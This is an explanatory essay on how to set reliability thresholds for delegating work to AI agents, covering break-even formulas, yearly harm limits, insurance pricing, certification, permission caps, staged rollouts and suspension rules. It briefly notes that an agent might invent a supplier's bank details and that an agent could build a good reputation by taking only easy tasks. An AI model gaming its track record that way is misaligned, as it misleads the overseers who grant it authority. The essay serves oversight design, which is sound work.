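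Xu and colleagues apply this test during a run, so that a person reviews an action only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. On 1,000 recorded runs by coding agents, their method cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They calculated the losses from written rules about what each action could damage, because agents have no history of insurance claims yet.

Often the job has to be done by someone, and the person who would otherwise do it also makes mistakes. If that person succeeds with probability *h* and using the agent saves *s* in costs, the agent is the better choice when

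*p* > *h* − *s* / (*G* + *L*)

where *G* is now the full value of the finished work. Suppose the person succeeds 99.5% of the time and the agent saves $50. With *G* at $100 and *L* at $10,000, the agent needs to be only 99.0% reliable. With *L* at $1 million, it needs 99.495%, so on high-stakes work a cheaper agent has to be almost exactly as reliable as the person it replaces.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar formula for choosing between an agent and a chatbot, and concludes that occasional very damaging failures favour adopting agents sooner. That follows only if the agent is more reliable than the chatbot but slower or more awkward to use. If the agent is cheaper and less reliable, such failures favour the chatbot.

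### Limits on total harm

An agent that is 99.9% reliable still fails about 10 times a year if it is given 10,000 tasks. If each success gains $100 and each failure loses $10,000, delegation is well worthwhile, because the year's gains come to about $1 million and its losses to about $100,000. Under the break-even rule, the required reliability is the same for every task, however many are delegated.

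It goes wrong when ten failures do more than ten times the harm of one. A small company might survive losing one major customer but not ten. It can also go wrong when the people who suffer the failures get none of the gains. In either case the overseer needs a second limit, on the total expected harm in a year:

number of tasks × (1 − *p*) × *L*

If an agent does 10,000 tasks a year, it must be 99.99% reliable to keep expected failures to one a year. For a 95% chance of no failures all year, it would need to be about 99.9995% reliable. The overseer could also stay within the limit of one expected failure by delegating only 1,000 tasks a year to an agent that is 99.9% reliable.

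A limit on the total number of failures also guards against failures increasing as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a department's staff do 10,000 tasks a year at 99.5% reliability and cause 50 failures. An agent that is 99.9% reliable fails a fifth as often, but if it is so cheap that the department gives it 100,000 tasks a year, there will be 100 failures.

The expected number of failures doesn't show how likely they are to happen all at once. If failures are independent, an average of 10 a year across 10,000 tasks usually means between 4 and 17 in a given year. The same average could come from a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a faulty model update ruins all 10,000 tasks. Xu and colleagues prove that shared failures like this don't average out, however many tasks an insurer covers. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments,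 so one fault could affect many businesses at once. An overseer can limit the damage by never moving all the work to a new model version on the same day.

### Three to five nines

Rabanser and colleagues want three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) for high-stakes autonomous work. By the break-even rule, that standard suits tasks where a failure does roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much harm as a success does good. Moving money or changing a hospital's records could easily be in that range, but many unattended jobs are not.

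The range is best treated as a warning about how far agents have to go, because it isn't derived from the losses that failures would cause. Certifying that an agent meets it would take between about 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure. For tasks that take a person a day, requiring this level of reliability amounts to a ban on unsupervised work. Rabanser and colleagues are more flexible in their recommendations. They want requirements to rise with an agent's autonomy, and they note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output.

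### Parity with people

Another approach is to require only that an agent match the people who do the job now. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for this using results from METR's contractors. Extrapolating those results suggests that people would succeed at about 3% of month-long tasks of the kind METR uses, so requiring a 50% or 80% success rate from an agent may hold it to a standard that no person meets.

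The task length up to which an agent is as reliable as people is very hard to measure. METR's data imply that Claude Opus 4.5 was at least as reliable as the human contractors on tasks of up to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure would be 36 minutes. The post that reports the larger figure warns against taking it literally and calls for better human data.

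A company can apply parity more easily to its own routine work, because it may already have records of staff errors. But an agent that succeeds as often as staff may still do more harm when it fails. An employee who can't find a supplier's bank details will usually ask someone, while an agent might invent them.

### Thresholds set by severity

Alenezi observes that a 94% success rate may be fine in one setting and useless in another, as the break-even rule predicts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of a failure by how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can undo it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could notice the failure before it did harm. Its ratings are illustrative judgments rather than measurements.

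An agent can fail at a task in several ways, so a single threshold can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose an agent makes a $100 mistake on 1% of tasks and a $1 million mistake on 0.01%. The small mistakes cost an average of $1 per task and the large ones $100. An overseer who looked only at the 98.99% success rate might try to fix the common mistakes, although the rare ones account for 99% of the losses. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity, as aviation does, avoids this problem, but the strictest limit then applies to the rarest failures, which are the hardest to measure with tests.

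### Permissions instead of a number

Some proposals focus on what the agent can do rather than set a general figure. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that using the same standards for very different agents creates either needless barriers or dangerous gaps. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises interim guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Under that guidance, organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. The more freely it acts, the stronger the controls should be, and those controls shouldn't rely on safety features built into the model.

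In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consulted on how financial firms should use AI. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies agents and sells insurance for them, opposes universal numerical thresholds for judging how critical a use of AI is. It prefers an approved "operating envelope" for each agent that limits the agent's tools, the value and speed of its transactions, and the records it can reach.

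*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The five levels depend on the user's role, from operating the agent directly to only observing it. To find an agent's level, testers first run it alone and then add human help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The paper does not specify that rate, but the break-even rule is one way to choose it.

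Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the loss from a failure, which lowers the threshold. If a spending cap cuts the worst loss from $10,000 to $100 on a task that gains $100, the required success rate drops from 99% to 50%. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would lose money even with the cap, so the overseer still needs to set a minimum success rate. A spending cap also doesn't prevent indirect harm, such as harm from a wrong figure in a report. It seems best to reduce the possible loss as far as practical and then calculate the threshold from the loss that remains.

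### What insurance would add

An overseer could check their estimate of the risk against an insurer's price. Trout and colleagues' pricing formula starts from severity, probability and exposure, then adjusts for the system's safeguards, its sector, the risk of many claims at once and the insurer's profit. If an insurer added a 20% margin to the expected loss and nothing else, covering a $10,000 failure on a task that gains $100 would raise the break-even success rate from 99.0% to 99.2%. A quote far above the expected loss would suggest that the insurer thinks the agent is less reliable than its owner does, or fears that many customers will claim at once.

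Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, so Trout and colleagues want them to use tests of each agent instead. Xu and colleagues' theory supports this only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions, because an unrestricted agent's next task may have little in common with its past ones.

Large test counts can give a false impression of precision. AINews' *ElevenLabs introduces AI agent insurance for enterprise voice AI deployment* describes an insurance policy for voice agents that depends on AIUC's certificate, which requires more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. These simulations are deliberate attempts to cause several kinds of failure, so their results can't be converted into a failure rate for everyday calls. If an agent instead handled 5,000 randomly sampled everyday calls correctly, that would certify about 99.94% reliability.

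### Three tasks

The table applies the break-even rule to three jobs, using illustrative dollar amounts. The last column shows how many trials must run without a failure to reach 95% confidence.

| Task | Gain | Average loss from a failure | Threshold | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting code for review | $300 | $300 | 50% | 5 |
| One supplier payment, no limits | $4 | $200,000 | 99.998% | 150,000 |
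| One supplier payment, up to $1,000 | $3 | $1,000 | 99.7% | 1,000 |
| Changing all live servers at once | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3,000 |
| Changing 1% of the servers first | $1,000 | $19,900 | 95.2% | 62 |

If a good code draft saves a developer $400 of work and costs $100 to review, the net gain is $300. A bad draft wastes the $100 spent on review. If the reviewer misses one bad draft in 20 and each missed draft does $4,000 of damage, the average loss per bad draft rises by $200 to $300, so the agent breaks even when half its drafts are good. Before delegating a long task, a team could require 20 good drafts out of 30 instead of five out of five. An agent that is right half the time would have a 5% chance of passing, while one that is right 70% of the time would have a 73% chance.

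The team can run this test on real work, since someone already reviews every draft. If it doesn't have time to review 30 large drafts, it can start with ones that take a few minutes each. It should also track how many bad drafts the reviewer misses, because the threshold would rise to 75% if the reviewer missed one in five.

A month of supplier payments is a single long task if the agent has free use of the bank account. Suppose there are 500 payments, a correct month saves $2,000, and one payment to a fraudster loses $200,000. The agent needs to get 99% of months entirely right, which allows about one such mistake in 50,000 payments. As with closing the monthly accounts, the test would take 25 years of records, and old invoices wouldn't contain the tricks fraudsters will try next. Benchmark results are also discouraging, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common way agents broke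 the rules in the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

The company could instead let the agent pay only existing suppliers whose bank details have not changed, up to $1,000 at a time, with the payment software enforcing these limits. If this covers 400 payments a month and saves $3 on each, the test takes two and a half months. During the test, the agent prepares these payments and a clerk releases them. The clerk still handles the other 100 payments each month. The software also needs a monthly cap for each supplier, because the agent could repeat one misunderstanding hundreds of times.

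A limit on total harm might be stricter than the break-even rule. At 99.7% reliability, the agent would make about 14 wrong payments a year. If the finance director will accept only two or three, the threshold becomes 99.95% and the test takes about 15 months. Until the agent passes, it can prepare the payments but not release them.

Suppose a successful change to the live server system saves $1,000 of an engineer's time, and a bad one takes the whole service down at a cost of $1 million. Few companies could find 3,000 comparable changes to test, and a copy of the system without real users may not reveal every fault.

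Releasing the change to 1% of the servers first, with an automatic reversal if errors rise, limits the loss from a typical failure to about $10,000. If the reversal fails one time in 100 and the whole service goes down, the average loss per failure is $19,900, and 62 clean changes are enough. The company must then show that the reversal works 99% of the time. That takes 299 clean trials, but the reversal is a short automatic procedure that engineers can rehearse with little effort.

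The agent can write and rehearse changes that can't be reversed, such as deleting the only copy of some data, but an engineer should run them. If even 62 trials are too many, an engineer can run all of the agent's changes. For high-stakes systems, Tomašev and colleagues also recommend granting access only when a task needs it and withdrawing it when the task ends.

### What a delegation rule should contain

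A rule should compare the threshold with a cautious estimate of the agent's reliability, not with its average score. If an agent succeeds on 98 of 100 test tasks, the lower limit on its reliability at 95% confidence is 93.8%, so it qualifies for work that requires 93% but not for work that requires 95%. Using the average score is especially risky when a company picks the best of several agents. If ten agents are all 95% reliable, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them scores 98 or more out of 100 by luck.

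The rule also needs to state the operational profile the estimate applies to. For the payments agent, this might be invoices of up to $1,000 from existing suppliers, each matched to an order. An invoice in an unfamiliar currency would go to a person, even if the agent would probably handle it correctly.

An overseer can then lengthen the tasks in stages. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, doubling the length roughly doubles the failure rate, so an agent that is 99% reliable on one-hour tasks would be only 98% reliable on two-hour ones. A cautious rule would require 99.5% reliability on one-hour tasks, or 598 trials without a failure, before the agent tries two-hour tasks. Someone would still check the two-hour tasks until the agent had a sufficient record on them, because the risk may rise during a run in ways that wouldn't show up in shorter tasks.

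Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar system of graduated authority, in which agents with little track record have spending caps and mandatory oversight. They warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Keeping a separate record for each kind and length of task makes this harder.

Approval should expire when the agent changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that lapse if the model, its tools or its environment changes, though a minor update could get a faster review. AIUC's list of triggers also includes changes to prompts, permissions, memory and the number of customers. It would retest only what a change affects if the company can show that the rest is unaffected.

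An expiry date for an agent's approval is a useful safeguard but not enough by itself. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, AIUC's certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical testing at least every three months. Even on that schedule, a provider could replace the model the day after a test. A company can reduce this risk by staying on one model version or by contractually requiring notice of model changes. When a new version arrives, the agent could return to supervised work instead of stopping altogether, so that it still does useful work during the retest.

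The overseer should decide in advance which failures lead to suspension. Suppose an agent needs to be 99% reliable and the overseer suspends it after three failures in a block of 100 tasks. An agent that has slipped to 95% would be suspended in 88% of blocks, one that is exactly 99% reliable in 8%, and one that is 99.9% reliable in about one block in 6,600. A single severe failure, such as paying a fraudster, should be enough for suspension.

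Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that automatically cancel an agent's permissions, and those of any agents it has delegated to, as soon as its record worsens or its behaviour looks suspicious. However, stopping halfway through a database change might do more damage than finishing it. AIUC therefore wants staff to be able to move an agent to a safe state and to test that this works.

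### The cost of being too strict

High thresholds can cost more than the failures they prevent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of tasks, and each success gains $100 while each failure loses $1,000. Delegating is then worth an average of $78 per task, so a company that refused to delegate below 99.9% reliability would forgo $780,000 over 10,000 tasks a year. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the hazard is constant, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about another year. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors, so the forgone benefits could be large.

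This is a good argument against one strict figure for every task, but a weaker one against a threshold based on losses, which would be 91% for this task. When failures are expensive, wrongly accepting an agent can also lose far more than wrongly refusing one. If a success gains $100 and a failure loses $10,000, refusing even a perfect agent forgoes only $100 per task, while accepting an agent ten percentage points below the threshold loses an average of $1,010 per task.

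A company can also get much of the benefit by having people check the agent's work, but it may not have enough people to do this. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the board's oversight proposals. Companies will probably have to use automatic tests for routine work and save their reviewers for irreversible actions.

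Sometimes waiting does harm of its own, as when a server has a security hole that attackers are already using. Not delegating is then worth less than nothing. If leaving the task undone costs *D*, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*L* − *D*) / (*G* + *L*)

If success gains $100 and failure loses $10,000, a $5,000 cost of delay lowers the required success rate from 99% to 49.5%. If an engineer could close the hole within the hour, delay would cost much less and the required rate would return to nearly 99%.
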